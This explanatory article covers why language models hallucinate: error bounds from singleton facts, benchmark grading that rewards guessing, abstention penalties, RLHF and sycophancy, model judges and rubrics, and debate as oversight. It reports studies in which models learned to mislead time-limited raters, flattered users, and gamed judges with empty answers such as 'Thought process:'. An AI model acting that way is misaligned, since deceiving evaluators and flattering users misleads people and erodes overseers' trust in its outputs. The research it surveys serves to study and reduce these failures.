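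A singleton is a question that appears exactly once in the training data with an answer. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. The theorem applies to arbitrary facts, meaning that the right answer to each question is drawn at random and the answers to other questions give no clue to it. Birthdays come close to this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares learning them to labelling photographs of pets with the pet's birthday, a task at which any algorithm would fail. With a probability of at least 99%, a model trained on such facts satisfies

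err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

Suppose there are 100 million training examples, 20% of them are singletons, and the model is perfectly calibrated, so δ = 0. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the second term of the bound is 2/364, or about 0.0055. The third is (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000, or about 0.0146. The bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 0.18, so at least about 18% of the model's responses will be false.

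The third term allows for bad luck in the sample, and it shrinks slowly.

| Training examples | Third term | Lower bound on errors, with 20% singletons |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | None (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

With fewer than roughly 330,000 examples, the formula gives a negative number, which is uninformative about the error rate. The formula is also uninformative at 100 million examples if the singleton rate is below about 2%. Country capitals appear many times in any large collection of text, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

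The theorem also shows that this lower bound can't be raised much. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated training procedure that memorises every answer it sees and spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers to the other questions. With the same numbers, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives the proof, whose main step resembles the two-worlds argument. If the answer to a question never appears in the training data, training produces the same model whatever the answer is. The proof can therefore treat the answer as if it were drawn after training. Whichever dates the model accepts in the quiz, it will on average be wrong half the time about that person. Doubling that error rate gives 1, so the bound on err includes the whole share of cases in which the source would state a fact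 absent from the training data. The singleton rate estimates that share.

The poet's birthday is a different problem because the text gives a date for it, which may be wrong. The text gives no date for an unseen birthday, but the loss still rewards the model for writing dates as often as the source does.

Kalai and colleagues say that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. The theorem doesn't give an error rate for any particular commercial model, because outsiders can't count the singletons in its training data.

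### Errors that singletons don't explain

Models are known for inventing references to books and articles, even though most publications appear in many places, such as CVs and other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also proves a minimum error rate for poor models. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two words before it. Suppose it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both predictions depend only on "out of", so the model will be wrong at least half the time no matter how much text it learns from. In a more recent example, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly answered 2 or 3 in ten trials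 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 answered correctly by first spelling the word out.

A model can also know a fact and fail to use it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models which of two similar scientists fitted a description that included one decisive fact. For example, a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had to answer with only a name. The models made many of these errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts, so missing knowledge isn't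 the only cause. Hu and colleagues think the models follow the more common association, here between relativity and Einstein, but they base this explanation on a theoretical model and not on the networks' internal states.

### Could a model avoid errors by giving up calibration?

The bound leaves open that a badly calibrated model might do better. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine this using an earlier, simpler framework by Kalai and Vempala, in which every statement the source can produce counts as a fact and everything else as a hallucination. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements that were not in its training data.

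When all the training statements are facts, a model can hallucinate only if it innovates, meaning that it produces a statement absent from the training data. Das and Srivastava prove that a model that innovates almost always hallucinates, under two assumptions. The first is that facts are rare among possible statements, with at most K of them. The second is that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact. If there are |U| unseen statements, a model that innovates hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|. With 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, that probability is at least 99.9%.

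They also bound the rate. For any chosen risk h between K/|U| and 1, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − h:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(h|U|))

In the same example, if 30% of the model's output is new and h is 1%, at least 27% of the output is false. Neither result depends on calibration or on the amount of training data. A model can spread its probability over many unseen statements, most of which are false, or concentrate it on a few, which are probably false too. Within this framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only if it never generates anything new.

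The theorem depends mostly on its second assumption, which often fails. A model that has learned to add can write a correct sum it never saw, because for such a model the unseen sums are not all equally likely to be true. The theorem is most convincing for facts without a pattern. Das and Srivastava extend their results to cases where unseen statements differ in likelihood by a limited factor, but with weaker bounds.

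They also ran a small test with simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges decided whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts judged not to be reviews closely followed the share of new text. This is a loose notion of hallucination, since a text can pass as a review even if it describes a meal that never happened.

Das and Srivastava interpret hallucination as what happens when a model innovates without feedback on meaning. Retraining the model based on evaluations of its output might let it keep innovating while hallucinating less, but their theorems don't cover that case.

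### Why hallucination isn't inevitable

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that language models will always hallucinate. They describe a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it never hallucinates because it answers "I don't know" to everything else. Its δ is large because it doesn't write the way people do, but a finished chatbot need not have a small δ. Some readers have still taken the preprint's results to mean that hallucinations are inevitable. *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations* (Storchan, 2026), a French commentary on the preprint, describes them as inherent in the statistical architecture of language models.

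So the theorem limits base models, which have only been through pretraining. Post-training can move a model away from the frequencies in the text and teach it to decline to answer. Declining doesn't always take great ability. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline to answer, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate its confidence.

A chatbot that abstains in this way can still be calibrated in the ordinary sense, since its confidence may match how often it is right. But its output no longer matches the source text, and δ measures how closely the two match.

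### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Finished chatbots still invent facts, even though they could avoid doing so by abstaining. To explain this, Kalai and colleagues point to the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Most of them give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p averages p points by answering and 0 by abstaining, so guessing scores better on average whenever p is above zero. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

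"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a response that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains hallucinations.

The effect appears in two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.

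| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini does better than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and scored slightly higher, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%. So it had been withholding guesses, some of which were right. OpenAI's summary gives somewhat different figures, taken from an earlier test, but they show the same pattern.

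Benchmark scores influence training only indirectly, and OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their scores, so a technique that makes a model abstain more may appear to make it worse. But the same scoring affects training directly when a right-or-wrong score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. The program that checks the sum of the primes below 20 gives 0 for both a wrong total and an admission of ignorance. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, makes this point in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*.

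### Setting a penalty for wrong answers

An old remedy from human exams is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability p expects

p − (1 − p)L

from answering. This is above zero when p/(1 − p) is greater than L. If the examiner wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, the expected score has to be exactly zero at p = t. Solving t − (1 − t)L = 0 gives

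L = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3, which is also the value in the Nature article. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise the expected score at any confidence above two thirds.

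The examiner can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving partial credit for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0.75, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

AI researchers have used penalties of this kind before. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has reported a "net score" that subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. By that measure, o4-mini would score −0.56 per question in the SimpleQA comparison and GPT-5-mini −0.05. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when the penalty is low and decline to answer when it is high, as students do when they know how an exam is marked. They want these explicit penalties added to the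 benchmarks that developers already care about, since separate hallucination tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards.

### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method on four models to see which kind of scoring would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know". They ran this in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. They compared the method with the models' ordinary answers, first without mentioning the scoring and then with the scoring stated in the question.

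Each cell shows the average score without the method and then with it.

| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Scoring not stated, penalty 1 | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
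| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowers accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model. But the share of wrong answers, which is the difference between the first two columns, falls by about two thirds, from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method despite this reduction in errors.

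When the scoring is stated, the method improves every score. In the "no penalty" column, though, the gains of one or two points come from a second attempt, not from abstaining. Abstaining makes no sense there, so the researchers used a different method, in which the model picks the better of its two answers.

The second column also raises a doubt about how much the open rubric adds. A penalty of 1 favours the method for all four models even when the question doesn't mention it, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the penalty has a separate benefit because the models adjust to it. GPT-5's score without the method rises from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question says that each error loses a point. The adjustment is far from complete, though. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse than always answering "I don't know".

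The experiment tested how scoring ranks a method, and nobody trained a model on the new scores. The method can also miss a widespread mistake, such as the guidebook's date for the bridge, because a model that has learned the mistake will probably give the same wrong answer twice and pass the test.

### Objections to changing the scores

Real users rarely say how confident they want a chatbot to be, and Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated threshold are closer to actual use. A model could learn to abstain properly when the question mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't. They reply that students also behave differently in exams and in everyday life, and that current benchmarks keep models in exam mode all the time. It is reasonable to hope that a model that learns to abstain properly under a stated penalty will also do so without one, but the SimpleQA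 experiment doesn't test this.

A model can also abstain too much. Kate Soule, who works on IBM's language models, told IBM that a model that says "I don't know" to every question isn't very useful. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions, and some of its withheld guesses would have been correct. Whether that is better than o4-mini's behaviour depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little damage, but a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill somebody. A single penalty for the whole benchmark can't reflect this difference, although examiners could in principle set a different penalty for each question.

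The scheme also assumes that every response is right, wrong or an abstention. A chatbot's biography of someone may contain forty sentences, two of them false and five hedged. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories deliberately simple and would like benchmarks to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

Some people have suggested changing pretraining instead, so that it penalizes a model less for "I don't know" than for a wrong prediction. Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, told IBM that this might have other undesirable consequences. Searching the web helps with many questions, but the model again has an incentive to guess whenever a search finds nothing useful.

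Storchan sees a commercial obstacle to changing what benchmarks reward. AI companies grew on the promise of ever more capable systems, and he thinks the change means revising that promise. If only one company adopts the new scoring, its model may drop on the old leaderboards while its competitors' models don't.

Finally, penalizing wrong answers requires a way to identify them. Kalai and colleagues note that the language models that grade many benchmarks sometimes accept long incorrect answers, in which case a bluff still earns points. Answer keys can also be wrong, and a penalty then lowers the score of a correct answer further. Suppose a key from 2017 still lists Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president, and a model that is 95% sure of its answer says "Cyril Ramaphosa". Right-or-wrong grading gives that answer 0 points, while grading with a confidence threshold of 0.9 gives it −9.

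## Approval by human raters and model judges

Developers have no answer key for most questions people ask a chatbot, so they can't deduct points for wrong answers. Instead, they have relied on approval from people, or from models standing in for them. These raters choose among answers, and training makes answers like the chosen ones more common. How closely their choices match the truth depends on the knowledge available to them when they choose.

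### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts with comparisons, because choosing between two answers is easier than writing an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to chatbots. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since political positions can change. The dataset records that the person preferred the second answer. That answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and a single comparison can't show which of these qualities led the person to choose it.

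The next step turns many such choices into scores. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, raters prefer each one half the time. If one scores 1 point higher, they prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question.

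To build the reward model, developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the comparisons. The loss for each comparison is −ln P(the preferred answer wins). The finished reward model can score answers that no person has read, which makes it practical to use millions of times.

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to earn a high average reward, minus τ times its distance from the starting model.

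### A misconception shared by 70% of raters

Suppose a question has one true answer and one popular false answer, both equally well written. Raters choose whichever they believe, and 70% of them believe the false one. If d is the false answer's lead in reward, the reward model's average loss is

−0.7 ln P(false wins) − 0.3 ln P(true wins)

The loss is lowest when the formula gives the false answer a 70% chance of winning, which happens at

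d = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

Hiring more raters from the same population only makes the estimate of the 0.85 more precise, just as adding more documents that give the guidebook's date only reinforces the wrong year for the bridge.

In the ideal solution to the training objective, the chatbot's new probability of giving each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/τ). The odds of the false answer against the true one therefore grow by a factor of e^(0.85/τ).

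| τ | False answers, if the model started at 20% | False answers, if the model started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 98% |

If 70% of raters prefer an answer, a chatbot trained with a weak penalty for drifting from its starting model will give that answer almost every time. With a stronger penalty, a model that was already confident of the truth hardly changes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the change in how often it appears is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting model behaves that way.

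When training pushes hard, the average reward can be a poor guide to which answers become more common. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model corrects it half the time and agrees otherwise. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers earn 0, and the tenth is charming enough to earn 4. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.4, and at τ = 4 the share of agreeing answers falls slightly, from 50% to 48%. At τ = 1, where training pushes harder, the share rises to 70% because the exponential gives the few charming answers so much weight.

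If 70% of the raters know the truth, the same arithmetic favours it by 0.85. A pretrained model continues superstitions and miracle-cure advertisements as readily as textbooks. Most raters recognise many such superstitions and advertisements as false, so their choices can correct what the model learned from them. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, the model it started from. Some of that gain may come from the human-written example answers that InstructGPT was also trained on. Still, the result shows that human feedback can reduce common misconceptions in a model's answers, at least those that the people giving the feedback don't share.

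### What raters can check

A rater who judges from memory provides no truth signal, but one who checks can. When a chatbot summarises a two-page letter and the rater reads the letter, her approval depends on its contents, so she would reject the same summary if the letter gave a different date. If she looks up a claim in an encyclopedia, her approval depends on what its editors wrote, which is usually better than her memory but still a written record.

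Raters often have little time to check answers. The best-known experiment on the effects of this is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which trained small models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading tasks then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

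For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, models were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests. The models' accuracy hardly improved on either task, but people approved of their answers more often.

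| Source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer than before on the programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

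However, these numbers need a large correction. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, which in roughly 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In the critics' rerun, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

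Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer base model, some smaller changes, and full passages for both the reward model and the model being trained. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer base model but again hid the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the model being trained, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the gain. They did not rerun the human study or the other two versions, though they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short.

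The critics accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute how often ordinary training produces that result. The original figures are a poor estimate of that frequency. In one study, the reward model had no access to the passage, so it could only push towards persuasive arguments. The other study's reward model had the passage and pushed towards correct answers, even though it was trained only on general user votes.

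### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, assistants that could identify the author often discussed it as a poem by Plath. Developers have since replaced all five models, so these figures don't describe current assistants.

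To analyze the training signal, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons between pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. They used GPT-4 to label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of approval. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about six percentage points.

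They also collected 266 misconceptions and compared three kinds of reply to a user who stated one. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time. The 95% figure overstates how strongly the reward model favors false replies, because the bare corrections gave no explanation and the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. Human raters, who couldn't look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

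More recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They used a language model to judge how strongly answers in three human-preference datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

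| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (website users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters in HH-RLHF, the dataset from which Sharma and colleagues drew their comparisons, favoured agreement, but more so when the user was right. Chatbot Arena is the worrying case, because its voters favoured agreement most when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even appropriate agreement could mislead a reward model, which may learn that agreement is good in general if most users in the dataset are right. They didn't train any models on the three datasets, so this remains a conjecture.

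Paid raters and users also have different things at stake. In the misconception experiment, the raters were not the people who held the misconception. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier studies in which users themselves rated sycophantic answers as higher quality and were more willing to return to the AI that gave them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. According to accounts cited by Shapira and colleagues, such failures came from training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals.

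Human approval isn't the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. One of the two behaviours it measured separately was deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already deferred in this way, and a claim from a professor had more effect than one from an unreliable stranger. This makes sense for a text predictor, because a statement in a document is usually evidence about what comes next.

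The second behaviour was giving up a correct answer when the user objects without offering a reason. Base models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained model gave in more often than its base. Released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their correct answers on the questions where they had been most certain. This behaviour already appeared after training on example answers, before any training on comparisons. Training on comparisons then reduced it in the Tülu 3 series, but each stage increased it in the OLMo 2 series. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

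Yao and colleagues also explain why earlier studies disagreed. Suppose a model initially favours the right answer by 2 in log-odds, and a user's remark shifts that preference by 3 towards the wrong answer. The model changes its answer. If post-training raises the initial preference to 6, the same remark no longer changes the answer. A researcher who counts changed answers will then report less sycophancy, even though the remark has as much influence as before. Stronger initial preferences also make it harder for users to correct the model when it is wrong.

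Shapira and colleagues propose adding a penalty for agreement to the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model. A penalty on agreement alone would also discourage a chatbot from agreeing with users who are right. To avoid that, developers need a way to identify false beliefs, which the ratings did not provide.

Post-training doesn't have to produce strong sycophancy, since recent models differ widely in how sycophantic they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, about 3,300 messages in which a user made a false, contested or unverifiable claim. The share of answers that agreed inappropriately ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, depending on the model. Placing a short profile of the user before the message raised this share for every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o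 Mini.

### Model judges and rubrics

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly use a model judge, a language model that grades answers. The judge may grade the answer as a whole, as a reward model does, or use a rubric. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and the reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

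Suppose a tourist asks a chatbot whether she can visit a certain museum on Tuesday. The museum closes on Tuesdays and opens from nine to five on other days. A rubric for this question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Factual? | What the judge needs besides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the museum is closed on Tuesdays | 5 | Yes | Nothing, because the criterion contains the fact |
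| Gives correct opening hours for another day | 3 | Yes | The opening hours |
| Answers the question in the first sentence | 1 | No | Nothing |
| Has a friendly tone | 1 | No | Nothing |

Suppose a model invents a museum's opening hours in a friendly reply, saying that it is closed on Tuesdays but open from ten to six on Wednesdays. The reply should score 7 out of 10, but a judge that doesn't know the hours may find them plausible and give it 10. Inventing the hours then earns a higher reward than leaving them out.

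The first of the two factual criteria states the correct answer, so it works as an answer key and can go out of date like any other. The second doesn't give the hours, so the judge must get them elsewhere. If it relies on memory, it uses what it learned from its training text. A strong judge can correct a weaker model this way because it has learned more of what people have written, but it can't check the hours with the museum.

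Developers can give the judge more resources, such as a source document or a search tool. Its approval of a summary then depends on the document, as a careful rater's would. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took a similar approach with their own grader, which establishes whether the user's claim is valid before classifying the response. It matched the verdict of human experts on 92.9% of 99 held-out examples.

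*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics as a reward for reinforcement learning. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared that approach with an ordinary reward model, training Qwen2.5 base models on 10,000 open-ended prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the rubric judge. The first column of results averages five tests of open-ended answers, several of them graded by other models. The second column averages four tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

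| Model and reward | Open-ended tests | Tests with definite answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, untrained | 9.6 | 65.7 |
| Trained with a reward model | 28.8 | 69.0 |
| Trained with a rubric judge | 28.3 | 67.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, untrained | 11.6 | 74.9 |
| Trained with a reward model | 37.3 | 77.1 |
| Trained with a rubric judge | 37.2 | 76.3 |

The two rewards raised scores on open-ended answers by about the same amount, and by far more than they raised scores on tests with definite answers. The open-ended scores mostly reflect whether another judge liked the answers, so they can't show that the answers became more truthful. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and a stronger judge or better rubrics might have led to larger gains.

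Jiang and colleagues propose a different reward that needs no judge during training. A model extracts key words from a good reference answer, and a program then checks whether the chatbot's answer contains them in the same order. This scored slightly higher than the rubric judge on both kinds of test. But it can fail as a measure of truth, because "The museum is closed on Tuesdays" and "It is a myth that the museum is closed on Tuesdays" contain the same key words in the same order.

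### How rubrics and judges fail

The wording of a rubric can reward falsehood. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Even with complete knowledge of the facts, a judge that followed this rubric perfectly could teach a model to leave errors uncorrected.

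To measure the effect, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B twice for each of 20 qualities, once with a rubric that emphasised the quality and once with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases with the first kind of rubric and 36.9% with the second, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and was still growing at the end. The effect is modest, and the researchers deliberately chose qualities likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, emphasising a quality sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can increase sycophancy, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in commercial training.

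Model judges also make obvious mistakes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues reported in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that judges often accepted responses with no answer in them, such as a single colon or the words "Thought process:", even though they had the correct answer for comparison. The researchers noticed this when a model in training stopped solving problems and began writing only openings like "Thought process:".

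An occasional error of this kind matters much more in training than in an evaluation, where few answers consist of a colon. If a model gives an empty answer once in a thousand attempts and receives full marks, the update makes empty answers more likely, and they soon earn more reward than honest attempts at hard questions. Because training changes which answers the judge grades, its average accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its safety as a reward. Developers can patch a known weakness by adding examples of it to the judge's training data, but they first have to find it. Programs that check answers have weaknesses too, but they don't accept a colon when the correct answer is 77.

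### Debate between models

Debate is an attempt to make approval follow the truth when the judge can't check everything alone. Two models argue for different answers to a question, and each tries to expose errors in the other's case. A person or a weaker model chooses the winner, and training rewards that debater. The method assumes that lies are easier to refute than to defend. If one debater misquotes a report, the other can point to the right page, and the judge only has to read that page.

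Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions from the same reading dataset as Wen and colleagues. The debaters could read the passage but the judges couldn't. A program marked quotations that appeared in the passage. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Selecting debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found when a single model argued without an opponent.

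The program that verified quotations accounts for part of this result, because it kept debaters from winning by inventing evidence from the passage. Few real disputes have such a tool. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate helped weaker model judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. On other tasks, including mathematics, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

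The main objection to debate, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, is that a false argument may be too complicated to refute. Suppose a debater presents a proof with two hundred plausible steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side can find the mistake. The honest debater can say that there must be an error somewhere, but she would have to say the same about a long, correct proof that she failed to follow, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart. Researchers have since looked for debate rules that prevent this, such as requiring debaters to show that they could defend each step, but these rules rely on assumptions about which arguments can be broken into steps that are stable enough to check.

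Debate also can't supply a fact that neither side has. If a poet was born on 2 May but every biography gives another date, the debater who argues for 2 May has no document to quote, while her opponent can quote every biography.

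## Rewards from checked answers in mathematics and code

A program that checks an answer by adding up the primes below 20 will reject a wrong total, however persuasive the model's argument is. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such programs instead of raters, so a model can't get a higher reward for answers that are charming or agree with the user. It is less clear whether the reward depends on the truth, because many of these programs only compare the answer with one that somebody wrote down. It is also unclear how much of the improvement from RLVR depends on correct rewards, since some models improve even when the rewards are random.

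### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model in 2024 and later used for R1. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same question.

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. DeepSeek used 16 per question, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).
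2. The verifier gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program calculates each answer's advantage A, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average.
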